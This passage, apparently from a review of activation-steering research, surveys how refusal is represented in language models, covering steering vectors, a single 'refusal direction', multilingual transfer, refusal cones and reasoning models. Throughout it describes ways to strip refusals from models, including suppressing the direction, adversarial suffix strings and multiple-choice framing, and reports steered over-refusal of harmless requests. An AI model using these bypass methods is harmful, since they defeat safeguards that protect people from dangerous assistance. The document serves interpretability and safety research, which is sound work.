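| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

For six behaviours, adding the vector raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score. Sycophancy fell slightly even when the researchers added its vector. Subtracting the refusal vector changed the refusal score more than adding it did, perhaps because the model already preferred the refusing answer and its score had less room to rise. With a system prompt to refuse everything, the refusal score rose to 0.95, higher than with steering alone. Adding the vector as well lowered it to 0.92.

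The researchers chose the steering layer by its effect on the same held-out questions used to measure it, which can exaggerate the effect. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, avoided this by using separate data to build the vectors, choose the settings and run the final test. Raj tested the same seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Gains on the selection data closely predicted gains on the final test (a rank correlation of 0.945), so the multiple-choice effects are not just a product of choosing a favourable layer.

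However, multiple-choice answers are a poor guide to what a model writes. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, moving the multiplier from −1 to +1 raised the multiple-choice refusal score from 0.42 to 0.89. When the model answered similar questions in its own words, GPT-4 rated how strongly it refused from 0 to 10, and the rating was 4.60 at −1 and 4.62 at both 0 and +1. Larger multipliers did change some replies. When asked for its favourite planet, the model with the refusal vector added began by explaining that an AI has no personal preferences.

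More recent results are better for free text, but steering also increased refusal of harmless requests. Wang and colleagues used contrastive activation addition as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B and judged written replies from 0 (no refusal) to 2 (clear refusal). The vector raised the average score from 0.46 to 1.36 on harmful requests and from 0.08 to 0.58 on harmless ones, such as drafting a resignation letter. With their own vector, built from lists of clues for words like "refusal" and "comply", the averages were 1.66 on harmful requests and 0.28 on harmless ones. Both vectors are differences of means in the same model, so the choice of pairs considerably affected how selective the direction was.

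### Other ways to extract a direction

The difference of means has two main competitors: principal components, as in Zou's work, and probes. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to tell the two sides apart from their activations, and its weights give a direction. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared all three on Llama 2 with the same data and the same layer. They also proved that the difference of means is the best single vector for moving the negative activations onto their positive partners, if error is measured by squared distance. Writing *d* for the difference within a pair and $\bar d$ for its average, the expected error of a vector *v* splits into two parts:

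$$\mathbb{E}\lVert d - v\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert d - \bar d\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar d - v\rVert^2.$$

Only the second part depends on *v*, and it is zero when $v = \bar d$. This result is only about distance, and two activations that are close together can still lead to different replies.

Principal components can fail because the direction in which the differences vary most may not be the one they share. Suppose two poorly matched pairs in the three-entry model gave the differences (1, 5, 0) and (1, −5, 0). Their mean is (1, 0, 0), which is pure refusal. But refusal is constant across the two differences and only topic varies, so the first principal component is pure topic. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every second difference, which makes the constant part vary. This helps only if the constant part is large compared with the other variation.

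On refusal, steering with the difference of means led Llama 2 to choose the intended answer 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a probe and 64% for principal components. It also did best on the other six behaviours. But the three methods' vectors differ in length as well as direction, and Im and Li tried the same small set of multipliers on each, so the principal components may have done worse partly because they were short.

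Probes often find almost the same direction as the difference of means. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the difference of means with a logistic regression probe in Llama and Qwen. For compassion, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. When two groups overlap, the direction that best helps a probe classify them may differ from the line between their centres.

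Another argument for the difference of means allows for the possibility that researchers' labels for truth or refusal may not quite match the concept the model uses. In a post for the research group EleutherAI, Belrose supposes that the model has its own linear score for some related concept, $\beta \cdot x + \alpha$, with unknown β. Belrose's only other assumption is that this score predicts the researchers' labels better than a constant guess does.

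That is enough to prove that β has a positive dot product with the difference of means, δ. If the dot product were zero or negative, the score would on average be no higher for positive examples than for negative ones, and under the usual measures of error such a score can't beat a constant guess. Adding δ therefore raises the model's score whatever β is. No other direction guarantees this, so the difference of means is the best choice in the worst case. Any other direction includes a part perpendicular to δ, and for some possible β that part lowers the score by more than the rest raises it.

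Because of this guarantee, the difference of means moves every concept that goes along with the labels. This makes it a safe way to move an unknown concept, but also an indiscriminate one. In the worked example, shortness predicts refusal better than a constant guess, so Belrose's theorem applies to shortness too, and adding (2, 0, −2) moves the activation toward shortness as well as refusal.

### When a direction is real

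Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence that a direction represents an attribute. These are whether the direction predicts the attribute in new texts (correlation), whether adding or subtracting it changes behaviour (manipulation), whether removing it impairs the behaviour (termination), and whether restoring it brings the behaviour back (recovery). In 2024, Arditi and colleagues ran both addition and removal experiments for refusal. For many other behaviours, the evidence is an average effect from manipulation, which can hide large differences between individual cases.

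Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They measured how the balance between the two answers shifted on each question as the multiplier increased, rather than only on average. In several datasets, it shifted the wrong way on almost half the questions. Steering hardly changed some behaviours, possibly because the model has no single direction for them or because the dataset combines several behaviours.

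Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters, and the words "Yes" and "No" for yes-or-no questions, across the two sides of the pairs. This kept a consistent preference for "A" or "B" out of the average, but steering was still easier towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. The letter and the word explained much of the variation in steering in some datasets and little in others. Behaviours that were easier to steer in one model also tended to be easier to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that the problem lies mostly with the data or the behaviour.

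*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found two warning signs across 36 such datasets that researchers can check for before steering. The first is that the pairs' differences point in different directions. In the worked example, both differences are (2, 0, −2) and have a cosine similarity of 1 with their average, whereas (1, 5, 0) and (1, −5, 0) each have a cosine of only about 0.2 with theirs. The second is overlap between the two sides when their activations are projected onto the direction. The study also found that seven ways of phrasing the prompts gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well. A vector that works is therefore weak evidence that it is the model's one true direction for a behaviour.

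Agreement among the pairs doesn't rule out a shared confound, either. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied a task in which models decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradiction items, a model almost always output "contradiction" when it succeeded and "entailment" when it failed. A vector built from these successes and failures therefore captured a preference for one label rather than better reasoning. One remedy the paper proposes is to balance successes and failures across the labels.

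#### Comparison with other directions

Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations will alter its answers, so researchers need to know what an arbitrary change of similar size would do. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B against several kinds of control, scaling every direction so that it changed the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount. None of 320 random directions had as large an average effect as the real vector. But this is a weak test, because the random directions were all nearly perpendicular to the real vector.

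A harder control used the same pairs but chose at random which side of each pair counted as positive. Four of the 320 resulting directions beat the real vector, so the vector failed the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. They then found that the control was flawed because the shuffled directions often still lay along the same line as the real vector. Random signs make the average difference much shorter, but rescaling brings it back to full strength, including the part along that line. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that beat it were above 0.8. Adding more pairs doesn't automatically fix this, because the part along the original line and the rest of the shuffled average shrink at the same rate.

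The random control is therefore too easy to beat, while the shuffled control partly compares the vector with copies of itself. In Raj's larger study, contrastive activation addition clearly outperformed random, shuffled and output-matched controls, which is good evidence of a real effect overall. However, averaging over shuffled directions can hide the overlap that Luo and colleagues describe, because about as many of those directions point against the original vector as along it.

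#### A direction that disappeared

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show how easily noise can produce a convincing direction. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged the answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?". The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively. To look for a direction behind this capitulation, the researchers recorded the activation just before the second answer and compared cases where the model switched with cases where it kept its answer to the same question, so that the topic would cancel out.

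The researchers measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen capitulation scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm, where guessing gives 0.5. In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen, the direction scored 0.81, but the researchers tested it on the same cases they had used to compute it. The dot product of any activation with itself is positive, so including a case in its group's average shifts that case's score towards the correct side. With only 52 cases and 1,536 entries per activation, this effect can separate groups even when their labels are meaningless.

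Their protocol has four safeguards:

- They left out all the cases from one question, computed the direction from the rest, scored the omitted cases, and repeated this for every question. Leaving out single cases would not be enough, because different challenges to the same question produce nearly identical texts.
- They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and reran the whole analysis, to find out what score meaningless labels would produce.
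- They ran the same analysis on an attribute that the activations certainly contain, namely whether the user had pushed back at all.
- They decided in advance that a usable direction had to score at least 0.70 and exceed the shuffled scores by two standard deviations.

In the pilot, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.53 when whole questions were left out. With the full data, the best scores were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, compared with shuffled-label limits of 0.574 and 0.581. Qwen therefore showed at most a faint signal, and Llama showed none that the method could distinguish from chance. The pushback direction scored 1.000 in both models.

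That perfect score rules out a broken analysis, but it doesn't show that the method would detect something subtle, because a prompt with pushback differs visibly from one without it. The result also applies only to very small models and to one position. A capitulation direction might exist in a larger model, in particular attention heads, or later in the reply. A firmer conclusion is that a score on the same examples that produced a direction is weak evidence for that direction when there are only dozens of examples.

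Aamir and Bin Adil planned to test the direction's effect on behaviour only if they could first read it reliably. They couldn't, so they never ran that experiment. Even a reliable reading would not have guaranteed that the direction could control behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a 2026 study of errors in medical question answering, found directions that carried information about a model's mistakes. Removing three of them cut a classifier's accuracy at identifying the type of mistake from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. Yet steering every answer along the component that these directions shared reduced performance by 12.1 percentage points, perhaps because the model also uses that part of its activations to work out correct answers.

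## Is refusal controlled by one direction?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models. Later researchers found the same pattern in other languages and in a different kind of language model. But they found other directions that affect refusal too, and models that reason in writing before answering fit the original account less well.

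### The argument for a single direction

The argument has two experimental premises and a conclusion:

1. Adding the direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, so the direction is sufficient for refusal.
2. Suppressing the direction makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, so the direction is necessary for refusal.
3. Refusal therefore runs through this direction.

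The 13 models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For each model, the researchers calculated the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They used pairs of prompts rather than pairs of responses and recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so no refusal text entered the calculation. The name "refusal direction" is therefore based on how the direction affects the model's behaviour, since the calculation alone would not justify it.

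Adding the difference of means to the activations of harmless instructions moves them, on average, to where the activations of harmful instructions lie. In tests on 100 harmless instructions, this made models refuse requests they normally answered. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, with little loss of general ability.

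These effects appeared in ordinary written replies, where contrastive activation addition had done little.

Arditi and colleagues also studied the direction without altering any activations. Some strings of apparently meaningless text make a model comply when a user appends them to a harmful request. The researchers compared one such string for Qwen 1.8B with random strings of the same length on 128 requests that the model normally refused. With a random string, the activations still pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the effective string, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. The direction therefore seems to play a part when the model runs normally, although this test covered only one string and one small model.

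The two premises are well supported for these models, but they do not show that the direction is the only one of its kind. Suppose a model first judges whether a request is harmful and then uses that judgement to decide whether to refuse. A direction for either the judgement or the decision could pass both tests. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and note that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

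### Other languages

The refusal direction found with English prompts also works in other languages, which suggests that it doesn't depend on English words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages, including German, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. Suppressing the English direction reduced refusal in all of them, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts also worked across languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages. Directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

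A shared direction does not make a model equally safe in every language. Before any steering, the models answered these shares of the 572 harmful test requests:

| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.23 for Chinese. Harmful requests that the models answered tended to lie between the two groups. The model may therefore have the same direction in each language but move less far along it when the request is not in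 English. The score is only a rough guide to safety, however, because Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although the model answered most harmful requests in Yoruba.

Yoruba was also the main exception to the steering results. Adding the English direction to Gemma lowered harmful compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, a much smaller effect than in most other languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B to test whether other languages with little training data behave the same way. Directions transferred broadly if they came from languages in which the model refused harmful requests at least part of the time, but had no reliable effect on any language if they came from languages in which it rarely refused.

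Ivanova had to allow for a ceiling effect. If a model already answers 90% of harmful requests in a language, suppressing any direction can raise that rate by at most 10 points, and a final rate near 100% may look like successful transfer when little has changed. Ivanova also found that the similarity of two directions only partly predicted whether one could replace the other. Refusal directions are therefore universal only to a degree, which depends on the model having learned to refuse in the language of the prompts.

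### Diffusion models and multiple-choice questions

A masked diffusion language model starts with a blank reply and fills it in over several passes, rather than writing from left to right, and every position can draw on the whole text. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) looked for a refusal direction in three such models. Two of them, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, normally refused at least 97% of harmful test requests, and suppressing one direction removed most of these refusals. The third, MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, normally refused only 26%, so there were fewer refusals to remove.

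In a left-to-right model, the template markers before a request cannot contain information about it, because the model processes them first. But in the diffusion models, directions from these markers worked about as well as directions from markers after the request. Steering had the most effect in the first passes, when the model was filling in the earliest parts of the reply. The direction also transferred between English and Chinese.

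The LLaDA direction had no measurable effect on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model. Shnaidman and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal directions depend on the architecture. But separately trained models may use different coordinates even when their architectures match, so the experiment would need a second pair of models, both left-to-right, as a control. The experiments do show that one direction can control refusal in models that generate text in two quite different ways. Shnaidman and colleagues tested this mainly by suppressing the direction, which supports Arditi's second premise more than the first.

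The format of a question can keep the refusal direction from activating. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, published in November 2026, uses a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the questions in open-ended form, but almost never in multiple-choice form. In Llama, activations for the multiple-choice versions were roughly a third as aligned with the refusal direction as those for the open-ended versions, and close to the level for harmless text. In Qwen, the difference was small and noisy.

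Choosing an answer letter appears to compete with refusing. When the researchers disabled the attention heads in Llama that contribute most to the letter, the probability of Llama's usual first refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling randomly chosen heads had little effect. Doing the same in Qwen didn't bring refusal back, so the causal evidence comes only from Llama.

In Llama at least, the same question gives different readings along the refusal direction in different formats, so the direction does not track dangerous subject matter alone. A high score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would refuse the open-ended version of a question. The effect of format may also help explain why steering with multiple-choice pairs changed Llama 2's choice of letter much more than its written refusals.

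### Cones of refusal directions

If refusal depends only on how far an activation reaches along the refusal direction, then moving the activation perpendicular to that direction should not affect refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Instead of averaging activations, they trained vectors to control refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. Some of these vectors affected refusal even though they were perpendicular to the difference of means.

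They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has this effect. Such a region has the form of a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

The vectors $b_1$ to $b_N$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the coefficients λ set how much of each to include. With two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane, which contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). With three, it looks like the corner of a room. The coefficients can't be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction should make refusal less likely, so combining positive and negative coefficients could cancel out the effect.

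Wollschläger's team tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and measuring how each affected refusal. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, the benefit of extra dimensions stopped at four. Larger models may have room for more refusal directions because their activations have more entries. Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

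Finding a cone of directions that control refusal does not rule out a single underlying direction. Suppose refusal depended only on the diagonal of the two-dimensional cone, about (0.71, 0.71). The edge direction (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with this diagonal, so adding it would move an activation 71% as far along the diagonal as adding the diagonal itself. Every other direction in the cone would move it at least as far. In a five-dimensional cone, an edge direction would still move it 45% as far. A steering experiment could therefore find that every direction in a cone affects refusal, even if refusal depends on only one.

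Suppression is a better test. In the two-dimensional example, suppressing one edge leaves half of the signal along the diagonal, and in five dimensions it leaves four fifths. If suppressing a single edge still prevents many refusals, either refusal requires almost the full signal or the edge affects refusal in some other way. To tell which, researchers have to find out whether the directions influence one another inside the model.

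### Perpendicular but not independent

Two directions can be perpendicular without controlling separate mechanisms. Changing an activation along one of them leaves its projection on the other the same, but this holds only for that activation, and later layers can carry information from one direction to the other.

Take the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the activation (2, 1). Suppose the next layer adds the first entry to the second whenever the first is positive, so the activation becomes (2, 3). If a researcher sets only the first entry to zero beforehand, the layer receives (0, 1) and leaves it unchanged. The second entry is then 1 instead of 3.

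Wollschläger's team observed the same effect in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means. When they suppressed either direction, the activations expressed the other less strongly in later layers.

The persona a model adopts can influence refusal in a similar way. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) examines a direction for a compliant persona, whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Adding the persona direction therefore only slightly reduces the activation's component along the refusal direction, but it reduces refusal considerably, so most of the effect must come through later computation. The two directions are still somewhat related, since their cosine similarities are several times larger in magnitude than those with a random direction, which stayed below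 0.045.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer *l* under study,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu).$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation, and $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation when μ has been suppressed up to layer $l$. In words, suppressing one direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other at any layer. In the example above, (1, 0) and (0, 1) fail this test even though they are perpendicular.

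The researchers then searched for refusal directions that nearly met the standard, both with the difference of means and with each other, and found several in each model they tested. Each clearly affected refusal more than random vectors did, although later ones were weaker than earlier ones. In Gemma-2-2B, suppressing several of them together affected refusal more than suppressing one. Combining differences of means from different layers did not produce the same gain, which suggests that these, unlike the trained directions, are versions of a single direction.

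This is the best evidence against a single mechanism, but the directions may be less separate than they seem. The researchers trained all of them towards the same target replies, which they generated by steering with the difference of means. They also enforced independence only at the last prompt token of harmful requests, so the directions could still interact elsewhere. A model may have fewer distinct mechanisms than the number of directions found, or it may have others that this search could not find.

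### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models may also decline harmless requests because they lack the information to answer or can't do what the user wants. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and professional advice. Two concerned requests beyond the model's abilities, including ones that treat it as a person with a body. Two concerned incomplete or unanswerable questions, and the last was over-refusal. Ten directions were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts, so differences among those ten came from the refused prompts.

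The 11 directions were clearly different. In Gemma, most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for refusals due to missing information or ability.

The researchers then added each direction while the models answered 200 test prompts, 100 that called for refusal and 100 that did not. Without steering, the models had answered half of each group wrongly. The table shows some of the results at the strengths the researchers chose for the main comparison. Each cell gives the share of prompts refused, first among those that called for refusal and then among those that did not.

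| Source of the direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Treating the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Incomplete questions | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |
| Over-refusal | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 100% |

Almost every direction made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. A model that refuses everything gets all the harmful requests right and all the harmless ones wrong, so its accuracy stays at about 50%, where the test began. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the replies. Steering with the "treating the model as human" direction led to replies about not being a person, while the direction for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion. Directions from safety prompts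 led to warnings about harm or illegality.

Directions can look different and still have the same effect if they share a component. Suppose each one has length 1 and consists of a common part *s* and a private part that is perpendicular to *s* and to all the other private parts. If the cosine between each direction and *s* is *a*, the cosine between any two directions is

$$a \times a = a^2.$$

A pairwise cosine of 0.5 therefore implies a cosine of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the common part, and the typical range of 0.4 to 0.6 implies about 0.63 to 0.77. Directions that are only moderately similar to each other may therefore all move a model strongly along the same axis. This simple model doesn't fit the nearly perpendicular pairs, which must share less or act on refusal indirectly.

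Sparse autoencoders provided more direct evidence of a shared component. These separate networks break an activation down into a few active features from a large learned set. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger number were active in only one or a few kinds. Adding a handful of refusal features reproduced the general increase in refusal, while adding random features had much weaker effects.

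Two other studies support the link between direction and style. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates Gemma-2-9B's refusal direction into two groups of features. One group made the model use the language of content safety to refuse 8 of 50 harmless requests, including one for help with learning Spanish. The other produced 7 deflections in a different style, and random features produced none in 150 trials. The numbers are small, and the second group's estimated effect was compatible with zero. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* also found that different directions changed the reason a model gave for refusing.

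Directions for different reasons to refuse may give similar trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal, but the method and the design of the pairs still matter. Most results in the table are close to 100%, and differences are hard to detect when a model already refuses nearly everything. The broader pattern did hold at weaker strengths, but all 11 directions were computed the same way, as differences of means. On XSTest, the direction trained by Wollschläger's team produced more refusals of harmful requests than a difference of means did at any given rate of over-refusal. In *AutoLexSteer*, changing the pairs was enough to make steering more selective.

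Suppressing directions showed the differences among the 11 kinds of refusal more clearly than adding them did. Suppressing a direction computed from safety prompts removed most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Suppressing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds had a much broader effect. Refusals for different reasons therefore share a large component, but the safety direction does not account for all of it.

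### Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model begins its reply right after the request, so the end of the prompt is a natural place for a decision to refuse. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, and then an answer. Its reasoning becomes part of its input as it writes, so the decision could form at any point in the text.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. They gave four open-weight models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt, then five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

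In all four models, scores varied much less among answers that followed the same chain of thought than among all answers to the same prompt. To illustrate the measure, if one chain always led to a score of 0 and another always led to 1, the standard deviation would be 0 within each chain but 0.5 across the two. If the model had decided whether to refuse before it began to reason, scores would vary as much within a chain as across all the answers. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, so the reasoning text almost completely determined the outcome, though this model refused most of the prompts anyway.

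The researchers then examined prompts where the choice of reasoning clearly decided the result. They cut each chain of reasoning after successive sentences and had the model continue from each cut. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, often settled on refusal or compliance in its opening sentence. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to nearly consistent compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually. The models also differ in size, so the training method may not fully explain this difference.

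A single direction still affected refusal in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Suppressing it typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5–30%, whereas Arditi's team found little effect on general ability. In these models, the direction seems to overlap more with whatever the model uses to reason.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of activations from that of the written reasoning. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal under several conditions, using 100 harmful requests that the model had always refused.

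| Reasoning text | Steering during the answer | Requests no longer refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39–43% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the original reasoning was left in place. It had far more effect when the model could also rewrite its reasoning, and the rewritten text retained about half of that effect after steering stopped. Part of what drives refusal is therefore in the reasoning text, and processing that text again can recreate the corresponding activations.

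Yang and colleagues conclude from the rise to 70% that the original reasoning actively resists steering. However, they did not test removing the reasoning without steering, so some of that rise may come from the removal alone. They also tested only one model, and Yamaguchi's results suggest that models trained by imitation may decide unusually early. The 94% figure is about as high as in ordinary chat models, which seems to conflict with the less reliable effect that Yamaguchi and colleagues found, partly in the same model. But the two teams used different interventions and scored answers differently. Yamaguchi's scores also depended on how specific and convincing an answer was, so a vague reply could count as a failure there and a success in Yang's study.

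Both studies show that one direction can influence refusal in a reasoning model, but the decision doesn't depend on that direction alone. This matters because the strongest models now reason before they answer, although none of these experiments tested the largest of them.

### Which claim survives

For safety refusals in ordinary open-weight chat models, changing the activations along a single direction has generally been enough to change whether the model refuses. But the further claim that only one direction matters in how the model represents refusal is false, or at least far too simple. Perpendicular directions also affect refusal, some of them with little influence on each other, and different reasons for refusing have partly different directions.

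*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, from October 2026, supports a similar division. A single direction was enough to suppress refusals that come from safety training, and several methods found one that worked. Across a wide range of ordinary queries, one direction did not give the same control over refusal. The structure of safety refusals also differed from that of refusal in general.

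This is compatible with the finding that any of 11 directions can make a model refuse almost everything. Adding a direction only has to activate one route to refusal to cause it, while suppressing a direction has to affect every route the model would otherwise use to prevent it. A direction can therefore be sufficient for refusal in general but necessary only for refusals of one kind.

The most defensible version of Arditi's claim is that, in ordinary chat models, most safety refusals depend on a shared component that one direction can control. The direction differs between models and varies with the prompts used to find it. It works across languages only to the extent that the model has learned to refuse in them. In reasoning models, the written reasoning can preserve or undo a refusal.

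## What the direction represents: judging harm, declining, or not knowing

Arditi and colleagues allowed that their refusal direction might represent harm rather than refusal, and prompt pairs alone can't show which it represents. A model may also decline because it lacks knowledge, for example when someone asks for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist. To find out what a direction represents, researchers need cases in which recognising harm, declining and not knowing occur separately.

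### Learning from a model's mistakes

Mistakes separate harm from refusal. When a model answers a harmful request, there is harm without refusal, and over-refusal is the reverse. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues used both kinds of mistake to test Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They first took the requests that each model handled correctly and formed two reference clusters from their activations, one of refused harmful requests and one of answered harmless requests. They then measured which cluster each mistake was closer to:

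$$s(h) = \cos(h, c_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, c_{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

where *h* is the activation and each *c* is the centre of a cluster. A high score places the activation nearer to the refused harmful requests. The result depended on the token position.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the last token of the request | Closer cluster at the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
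| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The first position therefore tracked harm, while the second tracked behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions, but the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake fell on the side matching the request's actual harmfulness in every model.

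They point out a weakness in this evidence. The later activations may also track harm, and the model may have misjudged these particular requests. It would then answer a harmful request because it treated the request as harmless, and the clusters at the end of the template would look the same. To rule this out, they had to change the activations and see what happened to the model's judgement.

### The reply-inversion test

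Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. This direction varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests made the models refuse, so counting refusals could not show whether the two directions represented different things.

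They therefore designed a question for which the two directions should produce opposite answers. The prompt states what the user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. With an ordinary request, a judgement of harm leads to a negative reply. Here it leads to an affirmative one. The researchers' slides illustrate the test with two requests:

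| What the user wants | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which in this context means that the request is harmless. If the direction represented a judgement of harm, adding it would reinforce "Certainly". The direction seems to make a negative word more likely, whatever that word implies about harm. The cake example is less informative, because the answer was already "No" and a direction with no effect would have left it unchanged.

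#### Is "No" a refusal?

A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post questioned this use of "refusal", arguing that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. If so, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal in the experiment, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

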